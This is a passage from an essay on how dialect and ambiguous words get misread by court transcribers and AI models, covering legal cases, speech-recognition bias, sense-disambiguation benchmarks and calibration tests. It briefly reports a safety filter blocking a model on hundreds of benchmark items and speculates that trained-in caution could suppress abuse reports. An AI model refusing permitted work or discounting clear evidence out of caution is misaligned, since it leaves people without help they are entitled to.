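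These figures are not an error rate for American courts. Nandgaonkar (2024), in *Reaction to*, a reply to Alger's article, objects that one small study in one city can't support claims about the whole country. The study's sentences came without context and contained more dialect grammar than most testimony does, which probably raised the error rate. But a witness in court usually says a thing only once, and in a noisier room. Even a much lower rate would matter over a long testimony. If independent errors changed a basic fact in 3% of sentences, a tenth of the rate in the study, a witness who spoke a hundred sentences would have about a 95% chance of at least one such change.

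### When a misreading creates an accusation

In a recorded interview with British police, a speaker of Jamaican Creole said that on hearing shots, "mi drap a groun", meaning "I fell to the ground". The written transcript had "I drop the gun". Rickford and King explain the error in *Language and Linguistics on Trial*. The transcriber took "drap" to mean dropping an object, although here it means falling. The Creole "a" means "to" but looks like the English article, and "groun" sounds much like "gun". A gun also fitted the story because the witness had just mentioned shots. The transcript made a bystander who had dropped to the ground appear to have been holding a weapon.

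An interpreter checked the transcript against the recording and caught the error, so it had no legal consequence. England provides interpreters for Jamaican Creole, but the interpreter says that many police officers resist using them fully, mainly to save money. Their excuse is often that "we can understand most of what is being said". The transcriber also understood most of the recording, including the shots and the running, but still made the error.

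American federal rules require an interpreter only for people who mainly speak a language other than English. Yet in 2010 the Drug Enforcement Administration advertised for nine translators of African American English to help with wiretapped conversations. Rickford and King observe that officials have accepted the need for translators when investigating suspects, but not when suspects or witnesses testify.

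A transcriber can also make a quotation look like a confession by omitting the words that show who is speaking. In a 2015 call from a California jail, a suspect said, "He come tell (me) bout I'm gonna take the TV". In African American English, "come" can express indignation and "tell me bout" can introduce a quotation, so "I" refers to the other man, whose words annoyed the suspect. The police transcript read "??? I'm gonna take the TV", which made the suspect seem to be announcing his own plan. The question marks showed that something was missing, but *Black English for Lawyers*, a primer in the California Law Review, quotes the transcript without them, and a model summarising the call could easily drop them too.

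The primer also discusses "tryna", which comes from "trying to" but often means "wanting to". Someone who says "I was tryna break in, but I decided against it" is probably describing a wish, but a lawyer might hear an attempted burglary. In 2021 a federal appeals court considered Facebook messages in which a defendant answered "Yea" when asked whether he was "tryna get ah glick", meaning a gun, and held that they showed he had attempted to trade for one. The primer argues that "wanted to get" is at least as natural a reading. If so, the probability that the message describes an attempt is at most about a half, which is far too low for the message alone to prove one.

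Denials with double negatives, such as "he didn't do nothing to her", can be misread, even by judges. In 2008 the Illinois Supreme Court described phrases such as "do not have no money" as "forbidden, self-cancelling usage". Some speakers also pronounce "I don't" as something like "ion", which, according to the primer, is easy to confuse with "I'm gon'", meaning "I'm going to". A man who says he doesn't hit his wife could then seem to be threatening to hit her.

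Transcribers sometimes write down false confessions even when the speaker's grammar isn't unusual. Alger describes a New York grand jury transcript in which a suspect in a double murder said that he "shot the dude". The court had accidentally made an audio recording, and a revised transcript corrected this to "shut the door". Alger doesn't say whether the suspect spoke a dialect, so the case may show only how alike the two phrases sound. Grand juries don't normally allow recordings, and without this one nobody could have proved the mistake.

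### When a misreading erases an accusation

In *United States v. Arnold* (2007), a witness had told an emergency operator, "he finna shoot me". "Finna" comes from "fixing to" and means "about to". The judges disagreed about whether the sentence described an ongoing threat, a question that affected whether the prosecution could use the call as evidence. The majority thought it did, but the dissenting judge thought the missing "is" counted against a present threat.

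Jones and Kalbfeld agree with the majority because speakers of this dialect can leave out "is" but not "was", so they conclude that the sentence can only mean "he is about to shoot me". That may be slightly too strong, because people telling a story often use the present tense for past events, as in "so he walks up to me". Rickford and King allow for this when they analyse other testimony. But someone on the phone to an emergency operator is much more likely to be describing what is happening now.

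In this case, knowledge of the dialect supports the accusation. A transcriber who "corrected" the sentence to "he was going to shoot me" would record the threat but not the emergency. Alger notes that judges and lawyers expect court reporters to tidy up grammar like this, even though the law requires a verbatim record. Appeal judges then rely on that record, under the rule that "if it is not in the record, it did not happen".

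A mistranscription can also remove a witness's identification of someone. Rachel Jeantel was on the phone with Trayvon Martin, a black teenager in Florida, until moments before George Zimmerman shot him dead in 2012. In an interview before Zimmerman's trial, she said she had heard someone say "Get off!" When asked whether she could tell who it was, she answered, according to the transcript, "I couldn't know Trayvon" and then "I couldn't hear Trayvon", so she appeared unable to identify anyone. A linguist who listened to the recording thought she had probably said "I could an' it was Trayvon", which would identify Martin as the person struggling to get free and support the case against Zimmerman. Zimmerman's lawyers used the transcript to discredit her when she said something different in court.

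Sometimes a misreading accuses the wrong person. *Black English for Lawyers* gives the invented sentence "the tall man knew John shot him". Most readers would think that John fired the gun. In African American English, the speaker may have left out "who" before "knew", which would make the tall man the shooter. A model that missed this meaning would falsely accuse John and miss the accusation against the tall man.

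The best-known case of a misread dialect word, the "lawyer dog" case from Louisiana, concerned a suspect's rights rather than the accusation against him. Police were questioning a man about alleged sexual misconduct with a juvenile when he told them he hadn't done it and asked, "why don't you just give me a lawyer dawg". "Dawg" is a friendly way to address someone, like "mate". Police must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for a lawyer, so he argued that a court should exclude what he said afterwards. In 2017 the Louisiana Supreme Court refused to hear his case. One judge wrote separately that an "ambiguous and equivocal reference to a 'lawyer dog'" was not a request for a lawyer.

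Only one judge gave the wording "lawyer dog" as a reason, though some retellings imply that the whole court thought he wanted a dog that was a lawyer. The request also began with "if y'all think I did it", which might have been another ground for calling it unclear. A comma before "dawg" would have made the request much harder to misread, but speakers don't say commas aloud, so the person or program transcribing an interview has to decide where they go.

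These cases don't show whether misreadings create accusations more often than they erase them. The 31% figure from Philadelphia covers changes in any direction, and most of the test sentences were everyday remarks that accused nobody. The cases also reached linguists and law reviews because someone noticed them, and a lost accusation is harder to notice than a false confession. This evidence gives no good reason to make a model lean towards either the grave or the benign reading of dialect.

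A default toward the benign reading wouldn't have helped much. The transcriber who wrote "I drop the gun" presumably heard only one reading, and a model with that default would make the same mistake if it never considered "ground". Flags and clarifying questions also depend on someone noticing the second reading.

When somebody notices a possible misreading, a simple question can settle it. At an inquiry in Australia's Northern Territory, an Aboriginal witness said he had seen "a half moon shining". A lawyer attacked his evidence because there had been no half-moon that night. An interpreter knew that "half" can mean a small part in the witness's variety of English, so a "half moon" is a crescent. The interpreter asked the witness to draw the moon he had seen, and the drawing supported his testimony. The request worked well because it didn't suggest either answer.

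### Transcription by machine

Software has trouble with dialect too. Five commercial speech-recognition systems of about 2020, including Apple's and Microsoft's, got roughly 35% of words wrong for black speakers and 19% for white ones. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that major systems still make far more errors for black speakers. Employers, teachers and doctors now use such software for job interviews, grades and patients' records, so its mistakes can do harm outside the courts as well.

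These error rates are of little use for studying accusations because they count every error equally. A system that writes "going to" for "gonna" makes the same number of errors as one that writes "gun" for "ground". It is more useful to know how often errors change the meaning of a statement about someone.

*Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English* (Walker, 2026) compared human and AI transcripts of Black English, another name for African American English, with transcripts of Standard American English. Both humans and AI made more mistakes with Black English, and the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in ways that could matter in a legal case.

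Grieshofer and Haworth (2026) describe the experiment in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the book that contains the study. They write that it used private transcription companies that American courts rely on, and that some transcripts added people who weren't there, much as "been" became "Ben" in Philadelphia. They attribute the mistakes to unfamiliar sounds, grammar and vocabulary, and to a lack of cultural knowledge, such as which names are common.

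The Black English speakers in the experiment were all men, and Walker adds the caveat "if these results are generalizable". But the comparison is more relevant to a court or housing office than a laboratory test of one program would be, because it covers services that people buy. It also suggests that replacing software with human transcribers, or the reverse, won't solve an office's problem on its own.

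Errors by AI may be harder to spot. A lawyer who reads "Wallets is the friend big" will probably ask for the recording, because the sentence is obvious nonsense. Modern software tends to produce fluent sentences, and readers have no reason to check a fluent mistake such as "I drop the gun". Software that tidies grammar makes errors even harder to spot by removing the unusual forms that might have helped a reader identify the speaker's dialect.

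Software usually works from a recording, which gives it one advantage over a court reporter who types as people talk. It can keep the audio next to each line of text so that a reader can play back a doubtful phrase. The interpreter in the Jamaican case and the defence lawyer in New York both needed a recording to prove the error. Walker recommends more training in nonstandard dialects for both human and machine transcribers, and wants courts to consult experts when Black English is part of the evidence.

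### Dialect in writing

Even with a perfect transcript, a language model has to understand the grammar. Zhou and colleagues (2025) and Mire and colleagues (2025) found that language models were less accurate on prompts in African American English than on the same kind of prompts in Standard American English. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies and extends the question to 50 dialects of English, including Jamaican, Nigerian, Welsh and Singaporean.

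Lucas and colleagues tested programs that detect disinformation. They took news stories, social media posts and health claims that other researchers had labelled true or false, and rewrote them using 189 grammatical rules. One rule turns "will join forces" into "finna join forces". This gave them about 195,000 texts. The rewriting is supposed to preserve meaning, so a detector that relies on meaning should give the same answer before and after.

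They scored the detectors with F1, which falls when a detector flags true claims or misses false ones. Most of the detectors trained specifically to spot disinformation lost between 1.4 and 3.6 points on human-written text. General language models without that training lost much more. Mistral-7B fell from about 89 to 78, and Llama-3.1-8B from about 87 to 67. On AI-written text, the specially trained detectors did slightly better after the rewriting than before, perhaps because they were picking up traces of machine writing that the rules left in place.

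In an analysis of 31,189 errors caused by the dialect versions, detectors had called about 27,000 true claims false and missed about 4,200 false ones. But detectors trained only on standard English tended to miss more human-written disinformation in 33 of the 50 dialects, while those trained on dialect text tended to flag too much. A developer who tries to fix one kind of error can therefore cause the other.

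The detectors' confidence is more worrying. In 81% of the cases where they wrongly called a true claim false, their confidence was above 95%. Under the values assumed earlier for the caretaker letter, a model with 97% confidence in the grave reading will go straight to the accusation without asking or flagging, even if it has misunderstood the tenant.

However, the test is only indirect evidence about accusations, because deciding whether a health claim is true is a different task from working out what someone said about a caretaker. The largest model tested was also much smaller than today's leading systems, with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training).

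The dialect text is also artificial and sometimes incoherent. One of the paper's illustrations turns a question about malware into "How can She in antivirus software develop malware to exploit vulnerabilities?" A detector may get this wrong because the sentence is broken rather than because it is in dialect. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier work in which native speakers accepted more than 95% of the rules' output, and they argue that real dialect would cause even more errors because its vocabulary and style differ too. That is possible, but real speakers also write sentences that make sense, which could reduce errors. Comparing the two effects would require disinformation that people wrote in their own dialects, and Lucas and colleagues say that no such collection exists.

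### Misunderstanding and prejudice

A listener can understand a dialect perfectly and still think badly of people who speak it. This prejudice needs a different remedy from misunderstanding. Lessons on "finna" will help an officer who doesn't know the word, but not one who knows it and thinks people who use it are liars.

The court reporters had both problems. They misunderstood many sentences, and in conversations after the experiment, many said they had assumed the speakers were criminals because of how they sounded. Some thought the recordings came from criminal trials. Jones and Kalbfeld didn't measure this attitude, so how much it contributed to the errors is unknown. They also stress that the reporters were professionals who wanted to improve and whose training hadn't prepared them for the task.

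Jeantel faced both problems at Zimmerman's trial. A juror called her "hard to understand" and "not credible". She testified for nearly six hours, longer than any other witness, yet another juror said nobody mentioned her in more than 16 hours of deliberation. People online called her an idiot and said she couldn't speak English, but Rickford and King found that her grammar consistently followed the dialect's rules. She also spoke Spanish and Haitian Creole.

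The two problems can reinforce each other. A listener who can't follow a witness may decide that the witness is confused, and one who already distrusts the witness may settle for the worst meaning, which Peet calls interpretative injustice.

The errors in DIA-HARM look partly like prejudice of this kind, although a program can make them without having any attitude. Lucas and colleagues traced many of them to grammatical forms that the detectors associated with fabricated claims. One was the "a-" in "a-going", which has nothing to do with whether a claim is true. If a summariser made the same association, it might give a tenant's dialect as a reason to doubt her, or treat a suspect's dialect as a sign of guilt. Dialect should affect p because it is good evidence of what a word means to the speaker, but it is not evidence that the speaker is dishonest or violent.

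An office could check its model for the two problems separately. It would collect complaints from dialect speakers and ask other speakers of the dialect to rewrite them in standard English without changing the meaning. The model would then paraphrase each original and, as a separate task, rate how serious and believable each version is. Wrong paraphrases would show that the model misreads the dialect. If the paraphrases are right but the ratings differ between versions, the dialect itself is affecting the ratings.

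An office that found the second problem could have one model translate every letter into standard English and another assess the translation. This would hide the dialect from the second model and so remove much of the cause of its bias. But the second model couldn't detect a misreading of "finna" or "tryna" from the translation alone, so the office would need to keep the original words beside it, at least for any sentence that might accuse someone. *Black English for Lawyers* similarly recommends noting the ambiguity when a lawyer can't tell whether a speaker used "talkin' bout" to introduce a quotation or just to mean "talking about".

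## How well models judge which sense is meant

Unless a model asks every writer what they meant, it has to estimate p, the probability that an ambiguous word was meant as a serious accusation. Even a well-chosen threshold gives bad results if that estimate is wrong. A model can pick the wrong sense, miss the second sense entirely, or state a probability that doesn't match how often it is right.

### How people choose a sense

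People settle on a meaning so quickly that they seldom notice a choice. In a 1979 experiment by the psychologist David Swinney, people listened to a story in which a man found bugs in the corner of his room. Just after the word "bugs", a string of letters appeared on a screen, and the listeners had to decide whether it was a real word. They recognised both "ant" and "spy" faster than an unrelated word, even if the story had already mentioned spiders and roaches. When the letters appeared a few syllables later, they recognised only "ant" faster. Both meanings apparently come to mind for a moment, and context then rules one out.

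How common each sense is also matters. In 1988 Duffy, Morris and Rayner tracked people's eyes as they read sentences containing ambiguous words. When nothing earlier in the sentence indicated which sense was meant, readers looked longer at words with two equally common senses. They read words with one dominant sense at normal speed, then slowed down later if the sentence required the rarer sense. An officer reading "the caretaker molested me all summer" has no such reason to slow down, because nothing later in the sentence conflicts with the common English sense.

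Anxious people tend to choose the more threatening sense. Schoth and Liossi (2017), in *A Systematic Review of Experimental Paradigms for Exploring Biased Interpretation*, describe how researchers measure this. The simplest method is to read out a word that could be "die" or "dye" and count how often people write the threatening one. Researchers can also show people an ambiguous word such as "arms", followed by "weapon" or "legs", and time how fast they recognise the second word. Timing makes it harder for people to give the answer they think the researcher wants.

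*Trait Anxiety Is Associated with Negative Interpretations When Resolving Valence Ambiguity* reports that anxious people's bias toward negative readings has appeared consistently with words, sentences and longer scenarios. For example, they were more likely to read "The doctor examined little Emma's growth" as being about cancer than about height. Familiarity may partly explain some of these results. Schoth and Liossi note that researchers haven't always checked which sense is more common, and patients hear the words for their own illness more often than other people do.

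Schoth and Liossi also suggest that health professionals may favour medical meanings because they are trained to err on the side of caution. A housing officer trained to spot abuse could likewise favour the abuse meaning of "molested". The officer's caution would then affect how they read the letter as well as how they respond to it.

### How often models pick the right sense

The best models now choose the right sense of an ordinary English word about 95% of the time. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on 4,861 words in context. For each word, a model had to pick one sense from a list in WordNet, a large database of English. WordNet draws very fine distinctions, such as between a week that starts on Sunday and any seven days, so the researchers also scored the answers after merging senses that mean nearly the same thing.

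| System | Correct, fine senses | Correct, merged senses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7% | 92.3% |
| Always picking the most common sense | 61.6% | 76.6% |

The merged score is probably more relevant to accusations, since merging would still keep "abuse sexually" separate from "bother". But most words in ordinary text are easy, which raises the average score. Three professional lexicographers reviewed 363 words on which models' answers had differed from the existing one, and all three chose the same fine sense only 35.5% of the time. On the reviewed words that stayed in the test, the leading models were right about 66% of the time with fine senses and 87.5% with merged ones. The ambiguous word in the caretaker letter is likely to be closer in difficulty to these words than to the average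 word.

The test was also easier than summarising a letter because it supplied the list of senses, while a summariser has to produce "bothered" without being given it as an option. Philippov and colleagues call their figures upper bounds for this reason.

Rare senses have traditionally been the hardest to identify. *Inspicio* (2026), which presents a system for finding word senses in historical languages and reviews earlier research, concludes that even the strongest systems are imperfect on rare or subtle senses. A bias towards common senses would cause false accusations with "molest", whose accusing sense is the common one in English, and missed accusations with words whose accusing sense is rare.

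The newer results suggest this bias is now small. Philippov and colleagues normally listed the most common sense first, and five leading model configurations chose it about 58% of the time, slightly less often than it was correct. When the researchers shuffled the lists, average accuracy fell by only 0.23 percentage points, so the models weren't simply picking the top option.

GPT-5.5 seems to handle rare senses better than the people who labelled an older collection of 226,036 words. It disagreed with 21% of their labels and chose the most common sense less often. The researchers then retrained three older programs on GPT-5.5's labels and tried them on tests that people had labelled separately. The programs gained 11.7 to 17.6 points on the less common senses and lost 0.5 to 3.3 on the most common ones, so GPT-5.5's labels were probably more accurate overall.

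The bias is clearer when a sentence contains few clues to the meaning. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on "may" and "must". "The caretaker may come into my flat at night" could state a rule about access or express a fear. The larger models favoured whichever sense was more common, but did substantially better when given more of the conversation. Philippov and colleagues likewise found that adding neighbouring sentences helped two smaller models more than any other single change to the prompt, although the gain was under one point. An office should therefore give its model the whole letter.

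A model can also fail to give any answer. A safety filter blocked Claude Fable 5 on 297 of the 4,861 words, nearly all from two documents, and the researchers had to use Claude Opus 4.8 for those. A similar filter in a housing office could block the letters most likely to report abuse.

### False friends and translation

Models do much worse when the confusion is between words in different languages. Liang and colleagues made their Arabic and Hebrew false-friend questions by translating a sensible sentence and then replacing the correct word with its lookalike, roughly the mistake a language learner makes. GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% on these questions, well above the older GPT-4o's 35.6% but still far below the scores for English words.

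Part of the problem is that models learn mostly from English. *Thank You, Stingray* (2024) tested false friends in several language pairs and found that most models couldn't tell the two meanings apart and tended to do best on English and German. In *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) tested whether models attach English meanings to foreign words. They translated 100 English words with many senses into nine languages and asked 16 models for five meanings of each translation. Another model then checked the answers against dictionaries.

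Between 33% and 47% of the meanings that models gave for Spanish words were invalid, depending on the model, compared with an average of about 20% for French and Italian. About 70% of the meanings rejected in foreign languages appeared in English dictionaries, which suggests that many errors came from English. A model making the same mistake could read a Spanish complaint containing *molestar* as a report of abuse.

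The Spanish figures may overstate the problem. Badanin and colleagues suspect that their Spanish dictionary entries were less complete, and a model has to invent two more meanings for a word that has only three real ones. The models were also from 2025 or earlier.

Translation can hide an ambiguity even when the model could express both meanings. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) had models translate ambiguous Chinese phrases into English 50 times each. One phrase could mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, produced the first meaning 40% of the time and the second 42%. After *instruction tuning*, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, it produced the first meaning every time.

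Different models also gave different meanings. The tuned Qwen3-8B always translated the phrase to mean the cat that protects its owner, and the tuned Qwen3-14B always translated it to mean protecting the owner's cat. A reader of either translation would see no sign of the other meaning.

### Whether models notice a second reading

GPT-4, the leading model in 2023, was poor at explaining what an ambiguous sentence could mean. For their paper *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a test called AmbiEnt from 1,645 examples. Crowd workers judged GPT-4's explanations of the possible meanings correct 32% of the time, compared with 90% for those in the dataset.

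Later models are good at finding ambiguities when told to look for them. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) describes business tasks with three planted ambiguities each. The models were told to find exactly three, which is a very large hint, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.88 out of 1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.92 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.96.

Models tend to choose one meaning and answer when they aren't told that a request is ambiguous. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) gave ambiguous requests to four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without mentioning the ambiguity. The models usually tried to answer at once and often assumed the wrong meaning. On one especially hard set of requests, most conversations contained at least one wrong assumption.

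Stories about other people's behaviour produce the same result. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash about social situations that the evidence couldn't settle. Only 9 of the 72 responses left the question open. The sample is small and GPT-4o is an old model, but a letter about a caretaker is closer to these situations than to a business task.

A model may detect an ambiguity even when it doesn't mention it. *Trick or Neat* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the numbers that models compute internally as they read, and these reliably separated ambiguous sentences from clear ones. Su and Cardie found that models recognise far more ambiguous questions than they query. They suspect that models learn to leave ambiguities out because training doesn't reward mentioning them.

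Mo and colleagues got much weaker results from open models, even when asking directly. Most did about as well as guessing when they had to say in one word whether a Chinese phrase was ambiguous, and larger models weren't reliably better. Letting them reason first made their answers more balanced. The written reasoning of one model, Qwen3-32B, showed several kinds of mistake:

- It saw only one meaning. For a phrase that could mean "the gardener who tends the garden" or "take care of the garden's gardener", it said that there was no other interpretation.
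- It looked for ambiguity in the wrong place, for example by objecting that "scientific evidence" is a vague idea.
- It found both meanings and then dismissed one as less natural. It noticed that a phrase could mean "all the damaged machinery" or "completely damaged machinery", but still answered that the phrase was unambiguous.

The last mistake is the most worrying in a summariser. A model could identify "bothered" as a possible meaning of "molested", rate "abused" as the more natural reading, and leave "bothered" out of the summary. An instruction to report every plausible reading might prevent that.

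An instruction won't help a model that hasn't learned the second sense. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example of a question about the film *The Jungle Book*, which has more than one version. A model that has learned about only one can't detect the ambiguity. Larger models identified more of the possible answers. An office could supply a short list of words that can accuse someone, with both senses of each, though it would miss any word nobody had thought to add. Models score about 95% on similar lists.

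### Whether the probabilities are accurate

A model that usually picks the right sense may still estimate p poorly when the sense is in doubt. The closest research to this question is on how well models rate a sense's plausibility. In *AmbiStory*, Gehring and Roth (2025) collected stories of four or five sentences containing an ambiguous word. A later competition had systems predict how plausible people would find a given sense, on a scale from 1 to 5. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.73 with people's.

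That is fairly good agreement for an old model, but it isn't evidence of calibration, because ratings that were always one point too high would give the same correlation. People's ratings also don't establish what the writer meant. Most English speakers would find "abused" very plausible in the caretaker letter even if the tenant meant "bothered".

Asking a model the same question many times and counting its answers isn't a safe way to estimate the probability of each meaning. For the Chinese phrase about the cat, this method would give a probability of 1 with one tuned model and 0 with another. The counts carry some information, since Mo and colleagues found that tuned models' translations varied slightly more in meaning for ambiguous phrases than for clear ones. But the counts are much too crude to distinguish a probability of 0.3 from one of 0.6.

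An office could check calibration by asking tenants what they meant and comparing their answers with the model's estimates. Suppose the model gives each of a hundred letters a 0.3 probability of reporting abuse. If it is well calibrated, usually between 21 and 39 of them will report abuse. A hundred answers are therefore enough to reveal poor calibration if the true share is 0.6, but usually not if it is 0.35.

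Low probabilities are harder to check. If a missed accusation is assigned a loss of 500, asking the tenant becomes better than assuming the benign meaning once the probability that they meant abuse passes about 0.01, and telling 0.01 from 0.02 takes many hundreds of answers. The check also misses tenants who don't reply, which skews the result if they are more likely to have meant abuse.

### When the stakes change the probability

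Even a good estimate is unreliable if it changes when someone mentions the stakes. Yamin and colleagues compared a model's probability before and after telling it the stakes, using 20 public datasets from areas such as medicine, finance and education. They turned 10 records from each dataset into short case descriptions, such as the one about the struggling student, and averaged five of the model's answers to get its starting probability.

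The researchers assigned five pairs of losses to the two possible errors, from a needless action being ten times as bad as a missed event to the reverse, so the correct threshold for acting ranged from about 0.91 to 0.09. They described each pair in eight ways, including as insurance, a bet and a ratio of losses. With two repetitions, each style of prompt produced 16,000 decisions.

They tested six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters. These are the results when the models gave short answers without reasoning first:

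| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that contradicted the model's own stated probability | About 25% to 50% | 16% to 43% with the least familiar kind of description, fewer with others |
| Shift in the probability after costs appeared, beyond random variation | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Cases where the model correctly said which cost was missing, if any | 11% to 43% | 85% to 99.7% |

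Before fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning helped the three strongest models apply the costs, so only 5% to 8% of their decisions contradicted their stated probabilities. For the other three, the figure was still 15% to 50%. Reasoning helped less in keeping the probability steady, which shifted by 0.10 to 0.27.

*Fine-tuning* means further training on examples of the task. Here, each example paired the model's original probability with the action that followed from it. The improvement carried over to subjects the models hadn't trained on, although the models' probabilities shifted two to three times as much on those subjects as on familiar ones. Most models did best with two fine-tuned versions, one to check whether both costs were present and another to make the decision.

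Yamin and colleagues didn't test frontier models, the most capable ones available. Citing earlier studies, they describe these models as "imperfect but fairly coherent decision-makers" whose actions can still diverge from their stated beliefs. But a housing office might instead run a small model on its own computers to keep tenants' letters private. Privacy is one of the reasons the researchers give for studying small models.

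The test also measured consistency, not accuracy, and none of its cases involved an ambiguous word. But shifts of this size would matter for the caretaker letter. Suppose the model's p falls from 0.3 to 0.1 when it reads that false accusations are harmful. With the earlier figures, it gives the benign reading, with a true expected loss of 15, instead of asking the tenant, with an expected loss of 6.55. A rise of the same size, to 0.5, does no harm here because asking is still the best action, but a rise can lead to a false accusation when the model has to choose between the two readings.

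An office can avoid much of this by splitting the work. The model estimates the probability p from the letter alone, in a conversation that doesn't mention the consequences of a wrong reading, and an ordinary program compares p with the threshold. The program can't change p, and it won't weigh those consequences incorrectly.

### Testing an instruction not to accuse

Most offices won't give a model numerical costs. They are more likely to write instructions like "Do not accuse anyone of a crime unless the evidence is clear." This is meant to make the model more careful about what it writes, but it could also lower the model's stated p. Whether it does is an open question, because Yamin and colleagues varied costs and descriptions, not instructions of this kind. Their results make it plausible, at least for small models.

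A lower p would make the office count its caution twice, once in p and again in the threshold. Suppose the tenant adds that she is afraid to be alone with the caretaker, and the model puts p at 0.75 without the instruction and at 0.55 with it. An officer who applies a threshold of 0.67 to the lower figure would treat the letter as a nuisance complaint. If 0.75 was right, that choice has an expected loss of 37.5, compared with 25 for the grave reading.

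The office could test for this as follows:

1. Give the model the letter with no special instruction and ask how likely it is that the tenant meant sexual abuse. Do this five times in separate conversations and average the answers.
2. In new conversations, add the instruction not to accuse. Ask for the probability again, and for a summary.
3. Repeat the second step with an irrelevant instruction of similar length, such as one about spelling and layout. This shows how much the answers move when any text is added.
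4. Repeat it with the opposite instruction, "Never overlook a report of abuse."
5. Do all this with at least a hundred letters, including some where the rest of the text makes the meaning obvious.

For the letter at 0.75, where the model would otherwise write "sexually abused", the results could look like this:

| Stated p with the instruction | Summary with the instruction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
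| 0.75 | "Bothered", or both readings | The instruction changed only what the model wrote, as intended |
| 0.55 | "Bothered", or both readings | The instruction also lowered the probability |
| 0.75 | "Sexually abused" | The instruction had no effect |
| 0.55 | "Sexually abused" | The instruction lowered the probability, but the summary didn't follow from it |

The summary alone doesn't show which of the first two results occurred, so an office that checks only whether its model has become more careful would miss the problem. The obvious letters help here too. If a tenant describes the caretaker touching her and the instruction lowers p from 0.98 to 0.7, the instruction is making the model discount clear evidence.

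A lower number could also mean that the model avoids writing a high probability next to the word "abuse", even though it would give that probability if the question were worded differently. The office can check by also asking how likely it is that the tenant meant "bothered". If there is no third meaning, the two probabilities should add up to 1. If the model gives 0.55 for abuse and 0.25 for "bothered", the wording of the question is affecting its answers.

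The instruction might bring p closer to the truth, but only by accident, because an instruction about accusations is not evidence of what a tenant meant. If only 55% of such letters report abuse, a model that estimates 0.75 is too high, and the instruction appears to fix this. The correction would disappear as soon as someone reworded the instruction, so fixing the estimate requires asking tenants what they meant.

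This test can only detect caution that comes from the prompt. A developer may already have trained the model to avoid accusing people, and the office can't undo that training to see what p would have been. To detect that caution, the office would have to compare the model's estimates with what tenants say they meant.
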